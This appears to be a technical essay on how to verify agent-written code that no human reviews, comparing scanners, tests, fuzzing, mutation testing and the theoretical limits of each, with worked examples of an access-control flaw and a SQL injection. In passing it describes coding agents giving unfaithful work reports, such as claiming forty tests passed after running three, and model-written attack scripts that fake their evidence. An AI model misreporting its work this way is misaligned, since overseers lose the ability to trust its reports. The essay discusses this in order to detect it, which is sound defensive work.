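# Verifying machine-written code that no human has reviewed

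## What human review did and what must replace it

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change to a program before it becomes part of the product. In most teams, the author submits the change with a description, as a pull request. One or more colleagues read it, comment on particular lines, ask for revisions, and then approve or reject it. The team merges approved changes into the shared code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as the light successor of code inspection, an intensive procedure with structured meetings and fixed roles. Teams use review to find defects, but also to improve the code, spread knowledge of it and share responsibility for it.

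Coding agents now often write changes to software. These agents are language models that edit files, run commands and report the results with little supervision. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about them, defines them by a loop in which a model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it. Some of this code reaches users without any human having read it. The question is what other evidence could justify shipping such unreviewed code.

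### How code comes to ship unread

The most obvious reason code goes unreviewed is the speed at which agents write it. Amazon Web Services recently published an emulator of its own cloud services, written by a large swarm of agents. The project had 29,684 commits (saved sets of edits) in its first three weeks, or about one a minute, day and night (Willison, 2026). Few projects move that fast, but the trend is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

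The most detailed record of what this does to review is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers a single mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used the firm's AI-tool logs and 196,212 pull requests, covering 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Pull request volume had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

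Human reviews with written comments also fell, from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals held at about half. The remaining 32% had no human review at all, but the share of code at this company that nobody read could be lower or higher than that. It could be lower because the developer who directed the agent may have read the change before submitting it, or higher because a reviewer can silently approve a change without reading it.

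It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one declined slightly over the period. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such counts miss incidents, slow decay and undiscovered defects. One would expect more defects to go undiscovered when no one reads the code.

Bodkin and colleagues looked instead at public repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. In both early 2024 and mid-2026, about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use had a review by a human other than the author. The rate for those with traces of AI use was typically about eight points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The low rates came from 42 accounts that each had 300 or more merged pull requests in at least one quarter. Their review rate was about 50% in early 2024 and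 has since dropped below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories active throughout the period. At He and colleagues' company, too, AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month. High volume therefore seems to reduce review of all code, whether or not a machine wrote it. These findings give little sign that reviewers skip machine-written changes because they trust them more.

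Newman and colleagues heard the same from reviewers, in 24 interviews and a survey with 2,590 respondents at one large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 47% said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". People who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, and if anything slightly more, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the first to turn to it.

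Most other figures come from surveys by companies that sell checking tools and have a reason to publish alarming numbers.

- Sonar, which sells code verification, asked more than 1,100 developers. They put AI's share of committed code at 42%, and 48% said they always check such code before committing it, according to LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026).
- CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% of them work in organisations that rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote.
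- The debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders. By their answers, 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully comprehends it, writes Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*.
- A testing vendor put its main result in the title of its announcement, TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026).

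That same month, Cawley (2026) reported on similar research for TechRadar in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, concluding that verification "has not kept pace with that shift".

These answers need careful interpretation, because a developer who does not always check may still check most of the time, and programmers were merging code they did not fully understand long before AI. Daws (2026) reported in August, in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, that manual checks still determine what reaches production. Willison notes that the developers of the database SQLite accept no agent-written code.

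Others have made it a policy not to read the code. The company StrongDM forbids human review. The best-known individual case is Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a standard book on readable programs. In a post of 23 July 2026, quoted in Seemann's *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), Martin describes his strategy as "to not read any of the code written by my agents". He instead constrains the agents with checks such as unit tests, coverage measures and mutation testing, which inserts deliberate faults to see whether the tests detect them. The practice soon became known as "no look" coding, and *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026) describes programmers as divided between those who insist on reading every line and those who think reading code is a mistake.

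Martin's position has since changed. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) recounts that on 19 August he wrote that he "barely" looks at the code, and that a few days later he described a loop in which one agent diagnoses problems, another fixes them and another audits the fixes. Seemann reports that by October Martin had "walked back on his harness use", the harness being the constraints around the agents. The harness was his substitute for reading the code, but Seemann does not report that he went back to reading it. Martin gave no defect counts to support his confidence in his results, so his case is better evidence of what a respected programmer was willing to try than of how well it worked.

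### Three questions in one reading

A person who reads a code change closely answers several questions at once, usually without distinguishing them. Three of these need to be separated because different checks address them: whether the code contains a dangerous construct, whether it behaves as required, and whether the author's account of it is true.

Suppose an agent adds a password-reset page to a website. The page must send the user a link that works once and expires after an hour.

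The agent may have generated the secret part of the link with a predictable random-number function, so that an attacker could guess it. This flaw is visible in the program's text, so it can be looked for with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. The tool, called a static analyser or scanner, produces alerts that each link one rule to one line of code. Many rules carry a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, which means building a database command from unchecked user input.

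Now suppose that the secret is sound, but the agent confused two units of time and made the link last sixty hours instead of sixty minutes. Nothing in the code looks dangerous. Catching this error requires dynamic verification, which means building the program, running it on chosen inputs and judging what it does. That judgment needs an oracle, which is whatever determines whether the observed behaviour is right. Here the oracle could be a test's expected value (after 61 minutes the page refuses the link). For a rewrite of an existing program, it could be the old program's output. A functional test checks that the program does what was asked on ordinary inputs, while an exploit test attacks the running program and checks whether the attack worked.

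Running code checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to exercise. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described a machine-written fix to a mail product that solved the problem at hand but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team discovered this only after merging the fix.

The agent also ends its task with a work report, a statement of what it changed, ran and established. Suppose the agent reports that all forty tests pass, but the command log shows that it ran three. Even if the page is flawless, this is an unfaithful claim, one that the agent's records contradict or do not support. Scanning the page or running the tests again would not expose it, but comparing the report with the log, the edits and the test output would.

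Human reviewers rarely made this comparison formally. They relied partly on knowing the author. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he used to review less rigorously when he knew the author typically wrote code that works, but that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Reviewers could also ask the author to explain a change, but this is becoming less reliable. Among the respondents, 24% said that at least half the time the author could not explain or justify a change; 49% said this was more common than before AI, and 26% said it was less common. When one interviewee asked why a piece of code was written the way it was, the author replied that the AI had done it and they had left it.

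The three questions can have any combination of answers. A program can pass every security scan and still do the wrong thing, and an agent can honestly report that it has built something insecure. A good result on one check is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a team that stops reading code has to work out which of the questions it no longer answers.

Reviewers also do work that none of these checks would replace. Of Newman and colleagues' respondents, 56% now spend more effort on whether a change addresses the right problem, which depends on what people want. Their exchanges with the authors of code changes feel less like mentoring than they used to, according to 62%. A team could have excellent scans, tests and audits and still end up with nobody who knows how its product works.

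### How to score a check

A check can err in two ways. A false positive is a sound program, or a sound line, that the check flags as faulty. A false negative is a faulty one that it lets through. Two ratios summarise how often this happens. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty programs that the check flags:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

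recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, 100 are faulty. A scanner flags 80 programs, 60 of which are faulty. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall is 60/100, or 60%, because it misses the other 40 faulty programs. Either number alone can mislead, since a scanner that flagged all 1,000 programs would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%. Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing about the faulty programs that the scanner missed.

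When people reviewed code, a reviewer might still catch a bug that a check had missed (a false negative), and a false positive only annoyed someone for a minute. Without a reviewer, the missed bug ships, and the false positive goes back to the agent, which may rewrite correct code. Dynamic checks can produce both errors too, since a test with a wrong expected value fails correct programs and passes incorrect ones.

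### Reading was never foolproof

Seemann's first reaction to Martin's post was to ask how anyone can know that code is correct without reading it, but he then dismissed this as an old programmer's reflex. People think code does one thing when it does something slightly different, and they miss off-by-one errors and places where the program changes data it shouldn't. He notes that some research ranks code review among the more effective ways of finding bugs, but that defects get past even critical and systematic inspection. A 22 August entry on Willison's weblog (2026) makes a stronger claim, that eyeballing every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change".

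Seemann therefore concludes that machine-run checks do not have to be perfect. Like self-driving cars, they have to be better than the people they replace. He does not think they are better yet, but he sees nothing in principle that prevents it. The standard seems right, but it is difficult to apply because neither he nor the field studies above report what share of defects reviewers catch. The available evidence does indicate that review has some effect. Bodkin and colleagues cite research from 2014 in which participation in reviews predicted software quality, measured by defects found after release.

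Whether automated checks can match human review also depends on which kind of review they are compared with. A careful inspection by a rested expert is hard to match, but at He and colleagues' company the typical human review in April 2026 was an approval without comment, and a mediocre set of automated checks might well do better. Some practitioners still want machine-written code to meet a higher standard than human code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, argues for this in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) about production code written by the company's model, Claude. He lists what Anthropic uses to maintain that standard, including automated security reviews and daily runs of fuzzers, programs that test software with large numbers of generated inputs.

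Reviewers are also accountable for the code they approve, and a lower defect rate would not replace that. Seemann imagines a fully automated release process that has fewer bugs than any human one but still produces a bug serious enough to end up in court. The developer tells the judge that the language model wrote the code, and the judge asks who signed off on the release.

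## How scanners and test runs reach their verdicts

Scanners examine a program's text and test runs examine its behaviour, so they can reach different verdicts on the same few lines. Suppose a coding agent has written a Python program that keeps its data in SQLite. The program has a page that shows customers their invoices and a helper that reports how full the invoice disk is.

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
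@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,)
    ).fetchone()
    if row is None:
        abort(404)
    return jsonify(dict(row))

def disk_report():
    return subprocess.check_output("/bin/df -h /srv/invoices", shell=True)
```

`show_invoice` runs when a browser requests an address such as `/invoices/17`. The line `@login_required` blocks visitors who have not logged in. The function then looks up invoice 17 and sends it, or returns error 404 ("not found") if it doesn't exist. `disk_report` passes a command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

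The invoice page lets any customer read every invoice by changing the number in the address, because the code never checks that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it. *AuthProbe* (2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who the caller is, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may do this to this object. The page performs only authentication. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint warning by Australian and US agencies, calls this flaw an insecure direct object reference and lists a 2019 breach at a US financial company that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. The code above closely follows an example in *CWE-566*, an entry in MITRE's CWE catalogue.

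`disk_report` looks more dangerous but is harmless. Its command never changes, and nothing a user types can reach it.

### Matching patterns in a syntax tree

A scanner first parses the source text into an abstract syntax tree, a nested structure in which each expression or statement is a node with its parts beneath it. The call in `disk_report` becomes roughly this:

```
Call
  function:       subprocess.check_output
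  first argument: the string "/bin/df -h /srv/invoices"
  keyword shell:  True
```

Matching against the tree is more reliable than a plain text search because the tree leaves out spacing and line breaks, and a comment that mentions `shell=True` does not appear in it as a call.

Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, builds a tree for each file and runs plugins on its nodes. Its rule B602 looks for commands that go through a shell. These are risky when they contain user input, because a user can type a semicolon followed by a second command. Bandit's source code shows what the rule does with each function call:

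1. It compares the function's name with a list of five, including `subprocess.run` and `subprocess.check_output`.
2. It looks for the keyword `shell` and decides whether the value counts as true. A variable in that position counts as true, whatever it holds.
3. It looks at the first argument. A literal string gives the alert low severity, and anything else gives it high severity.
4. It issues an alert with the line number and CWE-78, the catalogue's number for command injection.

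`disk_report` therefore gets a low-severity alert, with a message that the call "seems safe, but may be changed in the future". The rule's documentation also describes a medium level for fixed strings with wildcards, but the code returns only low or high.

Semgrep, another widely used scanner, has rules that resemble the code they match. The core of its equivalent rule, Semgrep's *python.lang.security.audit.subprocess-shell-true*, is two lines long:

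```yaml
- pattern: subprocess.$FUNC(..., shell=True, ...)
- pattern-not: subprocess.$FUNC("...", shell=True, ...)
```

`$FUNC` stands for any function name, the bare dots for any arguments and the quoted dots for any fixed string. The `pattern` line matches every `subprocess` call that uses a shell, and the `pattern-not` line excludes those whose command is a fixed string. In the rule's published test cases, a `grep` command with a user-supplied search term triggers an alert, while a fixed `echo` command does not. The rule doesn't flag the harmless line in `disk_report` either, although Bandit's B602, which the rule lists as its source, does.

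Semgrep's and Bandit's verdicts would differ more if the agent had first stored the command in a variable. According to Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax*, Semgrep replaces a variable with its value when that value is a known constant, so its exemption would still apply. Bandit's rule would raise the severity to high because the command would be passed as a variable name rather than a literal string.

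The verdict also depends on which alerts a team counts. Pourleyli, Das Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, treated a file as flagged if Bandit or Semgrep reported anything. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, kept only Bandit alerts of at least medium severity and confidence. Bandit's alert on `disk_report` would count in the first study but not in the second. A claim that code "passed Bandit" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

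### Following data through the program

Injection flaws often involve several functions, none of which looks wrong by itself. Suppose the agent also writes a search page.

```python
def search():
    return find("status = '" + request.args["status"] + "'")

def find(condition):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE " + condition).fetchall()
```

`request.args["status"]` is text from the web address, which a visitor can change. `find` would be safe if every caller passed it fixed text. Together, the two functions allow SQL injection, in which a visitor closes the quotation mark and adds their own database commands.

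CodeQL, an analyser from GitHub, is designed to find such combinations. It first converts the code into a database, which according to its documentation holds the syntax tree, a control-flow graph of the orders in which statements can run, and a data-flow graph. Each node in the data-flow graph is a part of the program that carries a value, and an edge joins two nodes if a value can pass from the first to the second. CodeQL's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes local flow, which stays within one function, from global flow, which also follows calls between functions and values stored in objects. Global flow takes much more time and computing power to analyse.

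Untrusted data often changes on its way through a program. If `x` comes from a user and the program computes `y = x + 1`, then `y` is a new value, but the user still controls it. Taint tracking adds edges for such steps. A rule then names the sources (where untrusted data enters), the sinks (where it would do harm) and often some sanitisers, which are operations that make it safe. The analyser reports a problem if a path leads from a source to a sink without passing a sanitiser. In the search page, the path has five stations:

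1. the text from the web address, which is the source
2. the longer string that `search` builds from it
3. the parameter `condition`, which receives that string when `search` calls `find`
4. the full database command that `find` builds
5. the first argument of `execute`, which is the sink

Semgrep can also track taint. Its rule *dangerous-subprocess-use*, for programs on Amazon's Lambda service, treats the incoming event as the source, shell commands as the sink and quoting functions such as `shlex.quote` as sanitisers. Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* describes an engine that analyses one function at a time, with cross-file analysis as a separate feature. An analysis limited to one function would miss the path through `search` and `find`.

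The graph is an approximation of what the program does. CodeQL's documentation lists several obstacles to building an accurate one, including library functions whose source code is unavailable, calls whose target is determined at run time, and variables that refer to the same memory. Semgrep's engine analyses every potential path through the code, including some that can never occur, and according to its documentation, users should expect both false positives and false negatives. When the engine encounters a language feature it does not support, it ignores the feature and continues without an error. An empty list of alerts for unreviewed code can therefore mean that the analyser skipped the relevant part.

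### Why no rule fires on the invoice page

`show_invoice` starts no shell and builds no command out of strings, so the pattern rules for those mistakes match nothing. Taint tracking finds that `invoice_id` comes from the web address and reaches `execute`. But `execute` receives the value as a separate parameter, which fills the question mark in the SQL command and cannot alter the command. CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* recommends this technique. The page has no SQL injection, so the analyser's verdict is correct.

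The problem is a check that the agent never wrote. *Authorisation of direct object references*, from the web security non-profit OWASP, makes the same point about a bank that uses account numbers in its web addresses. Safe queries do not protect the accounts if nothing checks that the user is the account holder.

MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis as "High" in its entry for this exact weakness, CWE-566, but "Limited" in its entry for the broader class, missing authorization (CWE-862). The low rating seems the better guide to what an ordinary scanner will do with the invoice page. Taint tracking can find places where a user controls the key of a database lookup, which would explain the high rating. But a rule that flagged all of them would also flag a public product catalogue, where anyone may look up anything, and pages that check ownership in some other function.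 MITRE gives similar reasons for the low rating, noting that tools have difficulty recognising custom authorization schemes and that some functions are open to everyone on purpose. Lunghi and colleagues likewise list missing authorization checks among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect.

Researchers have built analysers for this gap. *AuthProbe* describes BolaRay, whose developers identified four recurring models of who may access which objects in database-backed applications. The tool checks whether the code enforces the appropriate model. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a paper on detecting broken access control, cites MOCGuard, which looks for missing owner checks in Java web applications. A team could also write its own Semgrep rule that flags any query on the `invoices` table without a condition on the owner, but whoever writes it has to know that invoices have owners and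 that, say, the accounting department may see all of them.

### Building and running the program

Running the code avoids the need to predict its behaviour from its text, but it takes more preparation. The agent's own working directory is a poor place to do it. It may contain leftover files, edited settings or a library that the agent installed along the way, so tests can pass there and fail everywhere else. A careful build-and-run check therefore starts from nothing:

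1. **Fresh checkout.** A machine copies the code into an empty directory at a named revision, which it identifies by the commit's hash, a fingerprint of the project's contents and history. The result applies to that revision only. If the agent makes one more edit, it needs a new run.
2. **Pinned dependencies.** A lock file gives the exact version and checksum of every library. Without it, the program that users receive tomorrow may contain different code from the one that passed today.
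3. **Build.** The machine compiles the program, or, for Python, installs the libraries and packs everything into a container image. A failure here ends the check.
4. **Isolation.** The program runs in a container, which has its own file system and only limited access to the host machine. The container has no network connection, so faulty or malicious code cannot send data out and no test can depend on an outside service. The server and its tests can still communicate inside the container.
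5. **Start-up test.** The server starts with a new database and must answer a simple request within a set time. This catches missing files and misspelt settings.
6. **Functional tests.** The tests run against known data, for example a customer named Alice who owns invoice 17.
7. **Records.** The machine saves the hash, the commands, their full output and their exit codes, the numbers with which programs signal success (zero) or failure (anything else).

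Exit codes are useful because an agent can't reword them, but they can mislead. The Python test runner pytest returns 0 when all tests pass, 1 when some fail and 5 when it finds no tests. It can also return 0 when it skipped every test. If a script pipes the output into another program to save it, the shell normally reports that program's exit code instead of pytest's, so the code no longer shows whether tests failed. The saved output should therefore include the number of tests that ran.

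The agent that wrote the invoice page also wrote two tests for it.

```python
def test_own_invoice(client):
    log_in(client, "alice")
    assert client.get("/invoices/17").status_code == 200

def test_unknown_invoice(client):
    log_in(client, "alice")
    assert client.get("/invoices/999").status_code == 404
```

Code 200 means that the server sent the page. Both tests pass, and together they execute every line of `show_invoice`. The agent reports "all tests pass", and an auditor who checked the log would find this true. But both tests log in as Alice, so neither could have revealed the flaw, though a third test can.

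```python
def test_other_customer(client):
    log_in(client, "bob")
    assert client.get("/invoices/17").status_code == 404
```

This one fails because the server sends Bob the invoice with code 200. For this reason, Y-Security's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References* (2024) recommends testing with at least two users, each with their own objects. Swapping identifiers between users is easy to automate. *AuthProbe* describes an older tool, AuthScope, that works out which fields in an app's requests identify objects and then puts one user's identifiers into another user's session.

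Besides adding a second user, whoever wrote the test had to decide that Bob should get a 404. A tool that only watched the traffic would record a normal page with a normal status code. CISA and its partner agencies warn that not all dynamic scanners can detect this flaw, and those that can may need special configuration and custom rules. MITRE says that automated dynamic analysis may find interfaces that require no authorization, but that a person has to decide whether this violates the business's rules.

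### Where inputs and oracles come from

In the tests above, a programmer or agent picked each input and wrote down the expected result. Such example tests are easy to understand but cover only the cases somebody thought of. Other methods generate the inputs, so they need an oracle that can judge the output for inputs nobody has seen.

**Property-based testing** replaces the single expected value with a general rule. For the invoice page, the rule could be that for every user *u* and invoice *i*,

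status(*u*, *i*) = 200 if *u* owns *i*, and 404 otherwise.

A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates many combinations of users and invoices and tests the rule on each. When it finds a violation, it searches for a simpler one, here perhaps two users and one invoice. If three users own equal numbers of invoices, a randomly chosen invoice will belong to someone other than a randomly chosen user two times in three. Five such random pairs would all miss the flaw with probability (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. If the generator creates only one user, the test can't find the flaw however many pairs it tries.

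**Fuzzing** needs even less knowledge of the program. Many of the inputs a fuzzer generates are malformed, and it typically watches for crashes. Many fuzzers also measure which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts to vary them further. On the invoice page, a fuzzer would probably find a real but minor bug. A 20-digit invoice number doesn't fit into SQLite's 64-bit integers, so Python raises an error and the server returns a 500 error. The fuzzer would also retrieve many of other people's invoices but report none of them, since the server did not crash.

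**Sanitisers** are extra checks that the compiler inserts into a program, unrelated to the sanitisers in taint tracking. They make crashes a better oracle for languages such as C and C++, in which a program can write past the end of a block of memory and carry on with corrupted data. AddressSanitizer (ASan) places forbidden zones around blocks of memory, keeps one byte of records for every eight bytes the program uses, and stops the program at the first forbidden access. Programs typically run about half as fast with it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) reports operations for which the language defines no result, such as overflow of a signed integer. Both detect only errors that occur during the run, so people often combine them with a fuzzer. Neither would help with `show_invoice`, which is pure Python, although they could help if the page used a C library to draw a PDF.

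**Differential testing** sends the same inputs to two programs and compares the outputs. It suits rewrites, where the old program is the oracle. If the invoice page replaced an older one that refused Bob's request, replaying it against both versions would expose the difference. The test catches the flaw only if the recorded requests include one like Bob's and the old program handled it correctly, because two programs with the same flaw produce the same output. Harmless differences such as timestamps also cause false positives until someone filters them out.

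Language models can now also produce the attacks. Pourleyli and colleagues gave a model a program and a suspected weakness, and required it to look up the weakness and real examples before writing an exploit and running it in a Docker container. The model made five attempts of up to 30 rounds each, and the majority result decided the verdict. The vote protects against flukes but may also discard real flaws, because one genuine exploit proves that a flaw exists even if the other four attempts fail.

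A model that also writes the expected results may treat a bug as correct behaviour. For example, after reading `show_invoice`, which sends any invoice to anyone, it may write a test that expects Bob to receive a 200. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system designed to avoid this by separating the attack from the judgment. One model writes attack scripts without expected results, and a sandbox runs them and records a trace of inputs, return values, exceptions and side effects. To reach a verdict, FALCON first checks the trace for crashes and sanitiser stops, then runs 21 fixed detectors for signs of particular weaknesses, and finally gives any trace that remains unclear to a language model. The separation seems to make judging easier. GPT-5.2 was right 87.99% of the time when it judged traces, but only 61.16%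 of the time when it judged source code.

Attack scripts can also produce false evidence. A script may replace the function it is supposed to attack, or perform the forbidden operation itself and then report a leak. Le and colleagues reject such scripts, which made up 11.39% of those generated in one set of tests. They also distinguish "secure", meaning that valid attacks ran and revealed no violation, from "no evidence", meaning that no valid attack ran. A "secure" verdict covers only the attacks tried, whereas model checking aims to cover every possible state.

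### Testing the tests

Line coverage could not reveal the weakness of the agent's tests, since they executed every line. Mutation testing asks more of them. Each deliberate fault produces a "mutant" of the program, and the tests "kill" the mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them, and the score leaves them out:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

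Suppose the agent has repaired the page, so that it now refuses anyone but the owner.

```python
if row is None or row["owner_id"] != current_user.id:
    abort(404)
```

The tests are still the two that log in as Alice. Six mutants of these lines give the following results.

| Change | What happens in Alice's tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `is None` becomes `is not None` | Alice cannot open her own invoice | Killed |
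| `!=` becomes `==` | Alice cannot open her own invoice | Killed |
| `or` becomes `and` | Invoice 999 causes an error instead of a 404 | Killed |
| `404` becomes `403` | Invoice 999 gives the wrong code | Killed |
| The owner condition disappears | Both tests pass | Survives |
| `is None` becomes `== None` | The program behaves as before | Equivalent |

The score is 4 ÷ (6 − 1), or 80%, even though the surviving mutant is the original security flaw. Adding Bob's test kills it and raises the score to 100%.

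The faulty version of the page scores 100%, which is more worrying. Its condition is only `if row is None`, so only three of the six changes apply: the one to `is not None`, the one to `403` and the equivalent one. Alice's tests kill the first two. The missing check doesn't lower the score because the tool can only alter code that exists. Mutation testing was part of Robert C. Martin's substitute for reading code, yet here it would have given the vulnerable page a better score than the repaired one.

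### Costs and typical errors

| | Static analysis | Building and running |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Source code and a set of rules | A working build, test data, inputs and an oracle |
| Cost | Low, because the same rules serve many projects | Higher, because each project needs its own tests and environment |
| Speed | Often seconds; Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after every line a model wrote | Often minutes for a test suite, and hours or days for fuzzing |
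| Coverage | All code the analyser can interpret, including code that rarely runs, but only weaknesses that have a rule | Only behaviour that the inputs trigger, but any fault that the oracle can recognise |
| Typical false positive | Harmless code that fits a pattern, such as `disk_report` | A wrong expected value, an unreliable test or a faked attack |
| Typical false negative | A missing check, as in `show_invoice` | A case nobody tried, such as Bob's request |
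| Evidence | A rule and a line, sometimes with a data path | An input and an output that others can reproduce |

Scanning usually comes first because it takes little compute. Pourleyli and colleagues passed only files without alerts to the later stages, which suited their aim of counting the flaws that scanners miss. The same order could go wrong when used to approve code for release. If `show_invoice` and `disk_report` are in one file, Bandit's alert on the harmless `disk_report` sends the file back to the agent before anyone has attacked the invoice page. The agent may then rewrite the disk command so that it no longer uses a shell. Bandit flags that version too, under rule B603, which covers `subprocess` calls without a shell and also has low severity. The agent could finally switch to Python's built-in function for disk usage. The file would then pass the scan and all its tests, but Bob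 could still open Alice's invoices.

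## What theory says each check can establish

A better rule or one more test would have exposed the flaw in the invoice page, but other limits remain no matter how many rules and tests a team adds. Logicians and computer scientists worked out most of these limits decades before coding agents existed.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which reads a program's text, determines whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would finish if and only if it didn't finish, which is a contradiction.

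In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything one might want to know about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Suppose that a function `leaks` takes the text of any web program, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program would ever send an invoice to someone other than its owner. Now take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write a new program around them:

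```python
def t(request):
    run_in_isolation(a, i)       # ignore the result
    return leaky_page(request)   # sends anyone any invoice
```

If `a` finishes on `i`, then `t` goes on to send anyone any invoice, so `leaks` must answer yes. If `a` never finishes, `t` never sends anything, so `leaks` must answer no. Nobody has to run `t`, because passing its text to `leaks` is enough to learn whether `a` finishes on `i`. Since no algorithm can determine that in general, `leaks` cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property if a program with that property replaces `leaky_page`. (If a program that never responds already has the property, the argument uses the opposite property.)

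The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an analyser could in principle check them all, but one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

An analyser is sound if it misses no violation of the property, and complete if it raises no false alarm. In terms of the earlier ratios, a sound analyser has 100% recall and a complete one has 100% precision. Rice's theorem implies that an analyser that always finishes cannot be both. Either one alone is easy, since a tool that flags every program is sound and a tool that flags none is complete. It is harder to build a sound tool with few enough false alarms to be useful.

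Sound analysers overestimate what a program might do. Suppose a program divides by `x - x + 5`, and an analyser that tracks only ranges has established that `x` lies between 0 and 10. It calculates that `x - x` lies between −10 and 10, so the divisor lies between −5 and 15. It then warns of a possible division by zero, although the divisor is always 5. GNATprove, a verifier for SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language, has to prove that every such operation is safe. When a proof fails, the cause may be a real bug, but *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) also lists missing annotations and limits of the prover as possible causes.

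Pattern scanners are neither sound nor complete. Bandit, for example, raised a false alarm about `disk_report` and failed to flag `show_invoice`. Rice's theorem doesn't explain either error, because whether a call contains `shell=True` is a property of the program's text, which a scanner can check. The errors arise when people treat the result of that check as information about the program's behaviour. An empty list of alerts from a pattern scanner shows only that no rule matched, and doesn't rule out a whole class of faults as an empty list from a sound analyser would.

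The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so useful tools are still possible. An analyser could be right about nearly all the programs that people and agents write. It could also accept only programs written in a restricted language, or require the author to supply extra information that makes the question easier. Formal proofs, discussed below, use the last approach.

### What a run of passing tests is worth

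A test run avoids these difficulties because it concerns one input at a time. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He reached this conclusion by considering a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The multiplier will compute almost none of these products in its lifetime, but its users need every product it does compute to be correct.

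Testing a sample of inputs can still support a statistical claim. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in real use, and that a team tests it on *n* inputs drawn independently from that use. The chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

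*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. After 3,000 passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would still have 1,000 failures daily.

The bound does not depend on the size of the program. By the same reasoning, 45 passes are enough for 90% confidence that a program succeeds at least 95% of the time, whether it has ten lines or a million. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) found this troubling and thought the number much too low. One reason is that large programs often consist of many special cases, and good behaviour in one part is little evidence about a part that the tests rarely reach.

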